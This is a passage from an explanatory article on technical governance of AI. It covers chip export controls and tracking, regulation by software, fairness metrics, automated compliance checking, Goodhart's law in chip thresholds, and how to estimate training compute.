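# Technical governance of AI: governing through technical mechanisms, and the limits of doing so

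## What technical governance of AI is

Technical governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of technical tools and standards to inform, apply or enforce rules about AI. These tools include chips, software, trained AI models, hidden marks in AI-generated images, and methods of measurement. Governments, companies and standards bodies use them alongside older instruments such as statutes, contracts and inspections.

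Export controls on AI chips show how a rule built into an artefact differs from a rule on paper. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". Like most laws, the restriction threatens a penalty that officials can impose only after they find the offender, and they often fail to. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

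If a chip reports its location, its maker can tell when it is in the wrong country or stops reporting, without a tip-off or a raid. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would require companies to track their chips through location signals, inspection or written attestation. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the chip maker Nvidia has said it will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

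People use "technical governance" in two senses. In the first, technical work supports governance by people. For example, a signal from a chip can show an official where to look, and the official decides what to do. In the second, the technology itself regulates. A chip designed to stop working outside the permitted country would enforce that restriction without an official.

### What the rules apply to

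A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and there is no simple way to tell from them what the model can do, which is one reason so much of technical governance consists of testing.

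Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. Someone who steals the weights gets the product of the whole training process without having to train the model.

Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, meaning computing power and the hardware that supplies it. *The AI Regulator's Toolbox*, an introductory catalogue of governance proposals, describes compute as the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a developer can carry out. Training compute is the total used to train one model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is what the model uses each time it responds to a request.

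Compute attracts regulators because few companies control it. According to the same catalogue, the algorithms are generally known and most of the data is on the public internet, but cutting-edge work takes thousands of very expensive chips from a highly concentrated supply chain. A government that wants to influence AI development can therefore start with a handful of firms.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders, rather than only producing text or images. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) characterises agents by their ability to work from a high-level instruction, act directly on the world, pursue goals and plan over long periods. An agent can do harm itself with little human involvement, whereas dangerous text does harm only when somebody acts on it. Users can also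 connect an agent to new tools, which makes it hard for the developer to foresee what it will do.

### Technical work that helps people govern

The same survey, by 33 researchers, gives the usual definition of technical AI governance in the first sense: "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" here covers engineering, mathematics, the physical sciences and related fields. "Governance" covers the processes and structures for making, carrying out and enforcing decisions about AI. The survey's closest parallel is finance, where banks and their supervisors already use specialised software for compliance and oversight.

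Reuel and colleagues say technical governance of AI has three functions. It can identify a need for action. For example, someone who follows progress in AI video generation can better predict the risk from faked videos. It can also inform a choice between options, such as making developers register their models or making them disclose facts about them, where the better option may depend on technical details. Finally, it can enhance the options by providing a way to enforce them. Better ways to test a model using only its inputs and outputs would let independent auditors check safety requirements that only the developer can check now.

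Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, shows how badly governments need the informing function. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) reports that developers scored an average of 89% on the capabilities of their models, 47% on risks, 31% on measures to reduce the risks, and 15% on effects on society. Bucknall suggests that developers partly lack good ways to assess their models' effects on society. If so, a law requiring more disclosure would not be enough without technical research, which could improve those assessments.

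Reuel and colleagues map the field as a grid. One side lists six capacities, the things that someone governing AI needs to be able to do. The other side lists four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of a system in the real world). The table gives one example for each capacity.

| Capacity | What it means | Example | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating what an AI system can do and how it affects society | Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Models and algorithms |
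| Access | Letting outsiders examine a system or its data at an acceptable cost to privacy | An auditor sends approved queries to a training dataset and sees only the authorised results | Data |
| Verification | Checking a claim about a system | Confirming or refuting a developer's claim to have trained a model on a given dataset | Data |
| Security | Protecting a system's parts from theft, misuse and tampering | A casing round a chip carries an electric current, and breaking the current wipes the secrets inside | Compute |
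| Operationalisation | Turning principles, laws and goals into technical procedures or standards | Turning "protect consumers" into a licence that requires safety tests before sale | All four |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI and its effects change over time | A public database of incidents involving AI | All four |

Assessment means finding out, for example, what data went into a model, while verification means checking whether someone's claim about that data is true. Verification matters most when the person making the claim has a reason to lie.

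The grid maps problems more than it offers working tools. It comes with 101 example research questions, and the survey calls many of the tools it describes hypothetical and speculative. Even the ordinary tools have gaps. If a model doesn't show a dangerous ability in a test, the ability may be absent, or the testers may not have found the prompt that brings it out. Incident databases that depend on news stories miss incidents the news didn't cover. The capacities also conflict, since each additional person with deep access to a model is another way its weights can leak. The grid leaves out a company's internal decision-making, which the researchers considered mostly non-technical, so someone who used it as a checklist for regulating a developer would overlook the question of who in the company can stop a release.

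AI safety research is a neighbouring field that tries to make AI systems themselves safer, for instance by training a model not to deceive its users. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, an essay for people choosing a career, observes that they tend to see only two options: technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) and non-technical work on policy. They miss the technical work that policy requires. Safety research and technical governance also differ in who uses the results. A better way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests is useful first to its developer, whereas a certificate showing that the model now answering the public is the one the auditors tested is useful to everyone else.

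The boundary of technical governance is unclear in places. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their security row comes close to safety research, and they count a safety measure as governance only where it supports governance. A model that resisted malicious retraining would qualify because, besides being safer itself, it would give regulators an alternative to forbidding open-weight release or accepting the risk.

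### Artefacts that regulate

Legal scholars developed the second sense of the term in the 1990s, when many people believed that governments could not regulate the internet. Reidenberg (1997) argued in *Lex Informatica* that law is not the only source of rules on a network, because technical capabilities, design choices and default settings impose rules too. Most users never change the defaults, so a browser that ships with tracking switched on sets a privacy policy for millions of people. Reidenberg wanted policymakers to recognise these technical rules and encourage their use as an instrument of policy.

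Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, fitted the idea into a general account of regulation. Four kinds of constraint act on behaviour:

- Law threatens a punishment by the state.
- Social norms threaten disapproval by a community.
- Markets set a price.
- Architecture, the physical world as people find it or have built it, makes some acts difficult or impossible. A highway and a railway line between two neighbourhoods keep their residents apart without any rule on the subject.

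Law and norms mostly take effect after someone has acted, while a price or a wall takes effect when they try to act. The constraints also affect one another. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, but it can also work through the market by taxing cigarettes, through norms by paying for advertisements that make smoking less respectable, or through what Lessig calls the "code" of the cigarette by ordering manufacturers to cut the nicotine.

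Online, software takes the place of architecture, and people can rewrite software. In Lessig's example, a shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child but a website cannot, so laws that depend on age are hard to enforce on the internet. Lessig proposed a statute requiring browser makers to include a "kids-mode" that signals to websites that the user is a minor. At the time, two companies made 90% of browsers, so regulators would have had very few firms to supervise.

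AI chips are a close parallel. Once a chip has left the country, nothing about it shows where it is. A location signal would show this, and because the chip industry is concentrated, regulators can likewise work through a small number of firms.

Lessig counted software as a kind of architecture. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, agreed only in part. Like a locked door, software is automated, so once the programmer has finished, it handles every case without further human help. It is also immediate, because it prevents the forbidden act instead of punishing it afterwards. But software is far more plastic than physical architecture. Unlike an architect, a programmer can build any rule that she can state precisely. Grimmelmann's example is an imaginary drinks machine that serves only customers who have never hit or shaken another one.

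Grimmelmann pointed out that software regulates by applying fixed rules, without discretion. A judge can listen to a plea that the circumstances were exceptional, but a program uses only the facts that its programmer thought relevant beforehand. The rule may be invisible, and even its makers may not understand it. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, played worse chess than their machine and could not fully follow its choices. People also cannot ignore a software rule the way they ignore legal rules that nobody invokes. Software also breaks suddenly, since one wrong bit can stop a working program, and a hacker can exploit its flexibility to harm its owner.

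These traits make software a good regulator for some purposes and a poor one for others. Grimmelmann judged it well suited to online auctions and electronic stock exchanges, whose rules are simple and well understood, but expected problems with software meant to stop people from redistributing digital media. AI rules differ in a similar way. A rule about which country a chip is in depends on a question with a yes or no answer, but a rule against helping criminals break into computers depends on facts the software may never have, such as whether the person asking is the owner's security consultant.

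AI also complicates the part of Grimmelmann's account in which a programmer decides in advance how a program will respond to every possible input. A developer who trains a model to screen out harmful requests writes no rule that settles every case. The model learns a rough boundary from examples and may treat borderline cases in ways that nobody foresaw. The screening is still automatic and immediate, and no person exercises discretion over individual cases. But the boundary is imprecise, like that of a legal standard such as "reasonable care", and there is no judge who can explain where it lies.

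CITP's *Regulation by Software*, a blog response to Grimmelmann, relays a complaint from some early readers that if all designed objects regulate, including toothpicks and squeaky tennis shoes, then it is not very useful to observe that software does. Software's plasticity seems a sufficient answer, because programmers can make software enforce rules that a toothpick can't, such as the terms of an export licence.

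Wagner's *On Software Regulation* (2005) raised a more useful difficulty with Lessig's famous slogan "code is law". Wagner argued that software complements law rather than replacing it. People have a reason to build technical protections where they lack a legal right, and that reason weakens as the right grows stronger. The chip case fits this only loosely, since the legal prohibition exists but is weakly enforced. Even so, weak enforcement has created a demand for technology, and law is shaping the response. Nvidia announced its location checks while its chief executive was preparing to face questions in Congress about export controls.

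### Where a rule can be built in

A designer can build a rule into an artefact at any of five main places, which differ in what the rule can affect and who can remove it.

The chip is the deepest level at which AI can be governed technically. Besides reporting its location, a chip could limit how fast it exchanges data with others, so that buyers could not join many consumer chips into a supercomputer. A rule at this level applies whatever model the owner runs, but it also applies to owners who are doing nothing of concern. The hardware that makes large AI projects visible to a regulator could also be used to spy on ordinary users.

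Developers can build rules into the model itself. They train models to refuse certain requests, and researchers are trying to delete dangerous knowledge from the weights or make models resist harmful retraining. These rules are copied along with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can undo them by training the model further, and a small amount of data is often enough.

Companies can also control the software around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs and checks on who is using it. For example, a company could let its model help find security flaws only for users who have proved that they are cybersecurity professionals. The company can update these controls in an afternoon, but they apply only to people who use the model through its own service, not to someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

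Technical mechanisms can also act on an AI system's output. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated content that people do not notice but a detector can find. Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and with what tool. Both help people and platforms recognise the content later but do not prevent anyone from making or sharing it. They work only if the watermark or metadata survives and somebody checks for it, and metadata is especially easy to remove.

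Unlike the other mechanisms in this list, a written technical standard acts on people rather than machines. It sets out what a developer must test, measure or record, and in how much detail. Engineers and auditors can use judgement when they apply a standard, which software cannot, but they can also exploit its vagueness. Reuel and colleagues found that general guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization often lacks the technical detail needed to check compliance objectively.

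Choosing the place is only one of the decisions involved, and it is not the first. Someone who must decide whether a mechanism can carry a policy goal needs answers to five questions, roughly in this order:

1. Can anyone state the governance goal, the outcome that the rule is meant to bring about, precisely enough for a machine or an engineer to apply it?
2. What will the mechanism measure? It usually has to rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing the rule cares about. A chip's location is a proxy for who benefits from the chip, and an imperfect one, because a customer in another country can rent the same chip over the internet.
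3. Where should the rule sit, given who could remove it there and whom else it would affect?
4. How will somebody who does not trust the developer or the owner find out whether they have complied?
5. Who controls the mechanism, who can change it, and which parts of the problem belong to institutions, so as to avoid what critics call techno-solutionism, the reliance on technical fixes alone for social problems?

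In practice, answering later questions leads people to revisit earlier ones. Bucknall's example is compute thresholds, which impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Technical experts can propose which computations should count towards the total, and their choice affects how many models the threshold covers. Policymakers who see the results may realise that they wanted to cover only a handful of models, in which case they have to say so and the experts have to revise the counting method.

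## Deciding whether a policy goal can be written as a technical rule

If a compute threshold covers too many models, policymakers can correct the number. But most AI policy goals start out as words in laws and company principles, such as "fair", "safe" or "under appropriate human oversight", and a program cannot apply those words until someone decides what they mean in practice.

### Rules and open-ended standards

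Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, while a law against driving faster than is reasonable is a standard, as Korobkin (2000) explains in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*. A court needs to know only the car's speed to apply the limit, but to apply the standard it must also learn about the driving conditions and judge whether the speed was reasonable. Open-ended legal standards like this one are different from the technical standards that engineers write.

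Rules and standards differ mainly in when the law gets its content. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of a rule that lists the hazardous substances nobody may release into the water supply. An open-ended standard forbids releasing hazardous substances and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. A machine needs the content beforehand, because it can compare a chemical with a list but can't decide what belongs on it.

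A policy goal's complexity is a separate matter from whether it can be written as a technical rule. Kaplow points out that tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what a person should pay. A program can therefore apply a thousand pages of tax law more easily than the three words "drive with care".

Laws also move between the two forms. Suppose a law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and a court finds that an unheated flat isn't habitable. If later courts treat that decision as binding, Korobkin observes, the law now contains a rule about heating. A speed limit becomes less precise if judges keep excusing drivers for reasons nobody could have predicted. A goal that is too vague to write into software today may become specific enough after some years of court decisions.

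Korobkin also compares the work that rules and open-ended standards require. Rules take a lot of work to write, because lawmakers must think through many situations in advance, but little to apply. They suit disputes that recur in the same form. Standards suit rare or varied disputes, and fields where the right answer changes quickly. For example, a safety device that costs too much this year may be worth requiring next year. A popular AI model handles millions of similar requests, which favours rules, but the technology changes within months, which favours standards.

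### Fairness as a test case

Researchers have tried hard to turn fairness into mathematics. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova showed why they had to occur together. Four quantities describe how such a tool performs for a group:

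- The base rate (p) is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low-risk.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high-risk.

One equation connects them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

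It follows from counting people. The tool correctly rates a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group as high-risk. For each correct high-risk rating, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly rated as high-risk. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 80% of the people it rates high-risk reoffend (a positive predictive value of 0.8), and it misses 20% of reoffenders (a false negative rate of 0.2).

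| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The equation gives the same results: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. People who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A as in group B.

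Adjusting the tool only moves the inequality to another measure. The designer could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep the ratings equally reliable, but the tool would then miss 80% of group A's reoffenders, against 20% of group B's. The designer could instead let group B's false positive rate rise to 20%. Both error rates would then be the same across the groups, but a high-risk rating would be right 80% of the time in group A and only 50% of the time in group B. For a tool that makes mistakes, the conflict disappears only if the groups' base rates are equal.

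In Chouldechova's data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differed, the error rates also had to differ between the two groups at any cut-off where the ratings were equally reliable for both. Critics of ProPublica said it had set the cut-off for "high-risk" too low, but the error rates still differed substantially at the higher cut-off the critics preferred.

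Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters, and they cannot derive the answer mathematically. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) shows how the choice depends on the setting. When software screens job applications, wrongly letting someone through means an extra interview for the employer, while a wrong rejection ends the applicant's chances. In criminal justice, the priority may be to equalise the rate of mistakes that keep harmless people in jail.

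Measurement is still useful. Without ProPublica's count, nobody outside the company would have known how unevenly the errors fell. A legislator can use the equation to see what each kind of equality requires giving up, and to catch a vendor who falsely promises all of them at once. The measurements need checking too, because the police and prosecutors who produce the data can bias it, which would also bias the base rates.

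### What a formula leaves out

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Selbst and colleagues extend this point by identifying five errors that come from abstraction, the computer science habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings.

The framing trap is defining the system too narrowly. A vendor may guarantee that a risk tool's ratings keep racial disparities below some level, but judges decide who goes to jail, and they don't always follow the ratings. If judges depart from the ratings more often for one group, the guarantee fails even though the software works as designed. The portability trap is reusing a solution where its assumptions don't hold. A fairness module built for hiring may be wrong for a court, and court districts may also differ from one another.

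The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole of a concept. Under a guideline from US employment regulators, a hiring test is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Programmers have turned this "80% rule" into a measure of bias. In law, however, it is only the first step, so software that applied only this rule would reject some lawful tests. The employer may answer that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicant may reply that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

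The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes how the people around it behave. For example, judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, and may give dangerousness more weight than rehabilitation because only dangerousness is scored. The solutionism trap is starting from the technology and never asking whether to build it at all.

Engineers can reduce some of these errors, for instance by studying how judges use the scores before promising anything about outcomes. But they can't settle a political disagreement about what fairness means, and writing one definition into code favors one side. Chatham House, the London policy institute, went further in an analysis written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, arguing that testable numbers cannot capture fairness or trustworthiness. Numbers can still be useful for deciding when to start an inquiry, as the 80% guideline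 is, if people reach the verdict.

### Filters that cannot tell lawful from unlawful

A numerical threshold is harder to defend when crossing it triggers a block instead of an inquiry. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes content-sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make their "best efforts" to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. A large platform can do this only with automatic filters. Poland asked the EU's highest court to annul the provision because the filters would also block lawful material. A filter can recognise a clip from a film, but the clip may be lawful if the user is reviewing or parodying the film. Some exceptions to copyright also differ between countries.

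In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld Article 17 against Poland's challenge because of the safeguards that came with it. The Court repeated its earlier view that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content and so could block lawful communications. It also read the directive as requiring platforms only to make their best efforts against infringement, but to achieve a prescribed result in protecting lawful uploads.

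The judgment leaves some decisions to filters and others to people. A filter can handle works if the owner has supplied the relevant information about them. The law cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to make its own legal assessment to find it unlawful. In such cases, the owner may have to notify the platform after the upload appears. Users can complain about a wrongful block and get a human review, and they can also go to court.

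The Court accepted that a law may use open wording, such as "best efforts", to keep pace with changing circumstances, but it held that people need stronger safeguards when an automated process interferes with their rights. It set no maximum error rate, so engineers still have to work out how accurate an "adequate" filter must be.

### Turning legal text into automated checks

Much law can be written as software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of New South Wales, where officials translated the state's Community Gaming Regulation 2020 into code and the consumer regulator built a compliance tool on that code. Tax law is another common choice, according to *Machina Pauliana* (2026), because it consists largely of calculations and has fewer open-ended terms. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) describes banking procedures in which an event, such as a payment, triggers a check of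 the balance and then a transfer, but it finds few public collections of such rules that institutions could share.

Language models now help translate law into code. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model and legal experts together convert provisions into rules that a computer can run, which experts used to do by hand. Even advocates accept that some law should not be written as code. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes tax, data protection and the operation of machines as suited to code, and constitutional interpretation as unsuited. It notes that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to encode because legislators meant them to leave room for context.

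The EU's AI Act is full of imprecise terms. It requires AI systems in sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk, to reach "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness, and it requires developers to examine their data for "possible biases". *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns these and other duties into 43 pass-or-fail tests that run before and after a company releases a system. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the Act supplies no numbers, so they require the company to declare its own and record the reasons, so that an auditor can challenge them.

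For robustness, meaning here how well a system withstands attempts to manipulate it, they calculate the required pass rate as follows:

required rate = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the rate the developer claimed in its technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once available, an official standard. Suppose a developer claimed that its system resists 92% of attacks, the allowed drop is 3 percentage points, and the floor is 85%. The system must then resist at least 89% of attacks. If the developer had claimed only 80%, the system would have to reach the 85% floor. Companies can therefore lower their own target by claiming less, but only down to the floor, so it matters a lot who sets the floor. In the EU, standards bodies are partly responsible for setting it.

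To test for bias, the software sends a model the same request many times, changing only the apparent age, income, origin or gender of the user. It then compares eight features of the answers, such as how cautious they are and how strongly they recommend something. The model fails if any feature differs by a statistically significant amount. The test is clear, but its result depends on the number of requests. A biased model can pass if the software sends only a few, while enough requests can make a model fail over a trivial difference.

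Paul and Nandy compared their software with lawyers and engineers who manually audited two companies' systems. The software found all eight problems the auditors had found in a financial advice chatbot, and all four in a marketing text generator. With the software, the chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing the failures it had flagged. One problem was that staff rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the risks. Over three rebuilds, the rate of fabricated content in its answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%.

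These results support automated checking of duties that someone has already interpreted. They are weaker evidence that the interpretation is right, because the "problems" are departures from Paul and Nandy's own reading of the Act and the sample is only two systems. The software does not decide whether a system counts as high-risk, which determines whether most of the duties apply, because that is a legal judgement. It also leaves out the company's quality management, the formal conformity assessment, and registration.

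Another approach is to have a language model judge compliance directly. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a tool that compares a developer's description of an AI system with five laws and proposed laws, including the AI Act and California's privacy act. It takes under two minutes and costs about $3. To test it, three lawyers scored 324 pairs, each made up of a section of a description and an article of law, from 0 to 5 for how badly the description departed from the law. The tool's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the lawyers' median scores, and 94% were within one point of the median.

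The 94% figure overstates the tool's performance, because the close matches were concentrated among minor or absent violations. The tool tended to underrate severe violations. Yang and colleagues interpret this as caution, but in a compliance check underrating is the more dangerous error. The lawyers also agreed only moderately with one another (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the tool had no firm standard to match.

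PASTA is more convincing as a way to show developers what they have missed. Half of the 12 practitioners who tried it discovered obligations they hadn't considered. But the tool reads a description of the system, not the system, and one participant said they might simply delete whatever it flagged. Yang and colleagues do not offer it as a test of legal compliance.

Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, tested how accurately a language model judges compliance when text is written to pass its check. The model judged cryptoasset advertisements against two British financial standards. It was right 96% of the time on whether an advertisement was "fair, clear and not misleading", and 74% of the time on whether it would "deliver good outcomes" for customers. Sarkar then added reassuring statements to advertisements that broke the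 standards, for example that the client could afford to lose everything. Accuracy fell to 27% on "good outcomes" but held at 92% on the other standard.

The altered set had only 28 advertisements, and Sarkar alone determined the correct answers. The model was also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a newer one may be harder to fool. Even so, the drop is large enough to matter for how regulators use such a judge. It could help an honest company check its own drafts, but a regulator would use it on firms that gain by fooling it.

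Computers could also make open-ended standards more predictable without turning them into rules. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* gives the example of Montana, which once replaced a numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. It argues that the main drawback of such laws, uncertainty about how courts will apply them, shrinks as software gets better at searching past cases and predicting new ones. *Machina Pauliana* combines fixed rules and open-ended standards in a system for part of Dutch insolvency law. A hand-written program contains the fixed logic, and a language model interprets only the open-ended terms, using past judgments that the system retrieves. A lawyer who doubts the result can see which steps involved interpretation.

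### Signs that a goal is not ready for code

Several warning signs are visible before anyone builds anything:

- Experts disagree about the same facts. A machine cannot be reliably right about a question to which qualified people give different answers. A cheap trial is to have several of them decide the same thirty borderline cases separately.
- Reasonable measures conflict, and nobody with authority has chosen between them. If the engineers go ahead anyway, they will be making policy.
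- The decisive fact is out of the mechanism's reach, as when a chip's location signal cannot show who is renting the chip.
- People can pass the check without changing what they do, as when a developer deletes an awkward sentence from a description.
- The only source for the threshold is the company that has to meet it.
- Nobody can correct a mistake in time. Poland argued that a delayed upload can lose all its interest before it appears, and a later apology would not help its author.

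A goal with one of these problems may still contain a part that can be written as a rule. Nobody can yet write "effective human oversight" as a formula, but software can check that a person approved each irreversible action and that reviewers have enough time for the cases they receive. It can also flag doubtful cases for a person to decide. A vague goal may justify flagging cases long before it justifies blocking them, because a mistaken flag takes a reviewer a few minutes to clear, while a mistaken block stops someone who did nothing wrong.

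## Choosing what to measure

Regulators often use proxies because they cannot measure the thing they care about, even when they can define it. A law on dangerous AI models is meant to cover the models that could do serious harm, but nobody can observe the harm before it happens, and tests of a finished model give only partial evidence of the harm it could do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

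A useful proxy rises and falls with the thing it stands for. Ideally it is also available early, easy to check and hard to fake, but few measures have all these qualities. Counts of AI incidents are closely tied to harm but come too late to prevent it. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but compute is only loosely related to harm.

### What happens when people aim at a proxy

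In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy. Central banks had found that the quantity of money moved with the rest of the economy, so they tried to steer the economy by restricting the money supply. Banks then moved business into forms that the official figures did not count.

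Goodhart's law works through incentives. Before regulators use a proxy, nobody has a reason to change it without changing what it stands for. Once regulators use it, companies look for the cheapest way to change the number, which may leave the thing itself unchanged. So it helps to ask how much a company would have to spend to change a proposed proxy without changing anything else.

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of AI chips that met two conditions. A chip's processing performance, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second (624 × 8 = 4,992) and transfer data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

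Within about a month Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing performance but a transfer rate of 400. It later made the H800 by slowing the links of its newer, much faster H100 in the same way. Nvidia could legally sell both to China. Slow links matter only when many chips work together, and engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

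In October 2023 the US government stopped using the transfer rate and restricted any chip with a performance of 4,800 or more. It also restricted chips with a performance of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was 5.92 or more. Without a density limit, a manufacturer could have split one large chip into several small ones, each under the performance limit, for the buyer to join together. A lower tier covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

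Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

| Chip | Performance | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

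Nvidia designed chips to fit under both the 2022 and 2023 rules, but its customers lost much more performance under the second. To meet the 2022 rule, Nvidia cut the A100's transfer rate by a third and left its processing speed unchanged. To meet the 2023 rule, it cut the H100's processing performance, which is most of what a developer needs for training, by about 85%. A limit can therefore still work when companies design products to fit under it, as long as they have to give up the capability that worries the regulator.

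The 2023 rule had a gap of its own, because it did not measure memory. The H20 could read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 and for chips that matched its memory or transfer speeds, though within months it agreed to grant licences. (None of these limits does anything about smuggling, which is a separate problem.)

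### How to calculate training compute

Rules about AI models, as opposed to chips, have mostly relied on training compute. A developer can estimate it from the number of parameters in the model (N) and the number of tokens in its training text (D). Parameters are the model's adjustable values, mostly weights, and tokens are words or fragments of words.

For each token, the program multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This produces a prediction. The program then works backwards from the error in the prediction to find out how to adjust each parameter. Working backwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter, because the program has to trace the error both to the parameters and to the intermediate results that they produced. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

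training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware gives a second estimate. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s, which can each do about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision Meta mainly used. At full speed the chips would have done about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Large training runs typically reach a third to a half of full speed, which gives an estimate of 3.7 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can therefore notice if the company's declared figure is far too low.

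The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Llama 3.1 405B is above this threshold but below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on larger models until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information, also uses 10^26.

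The formula leaves some decisions to the people who write the rule. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so N should count only those. Developers also train models further after the main run, and they may use one model to write training text for another. Under the AI Act's recitals, the compute for both activities counts towards the total. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the threshold by moving work out of the main run.

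### Why compute thresholds age

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability needs an amount of compute C today, after t years it needs

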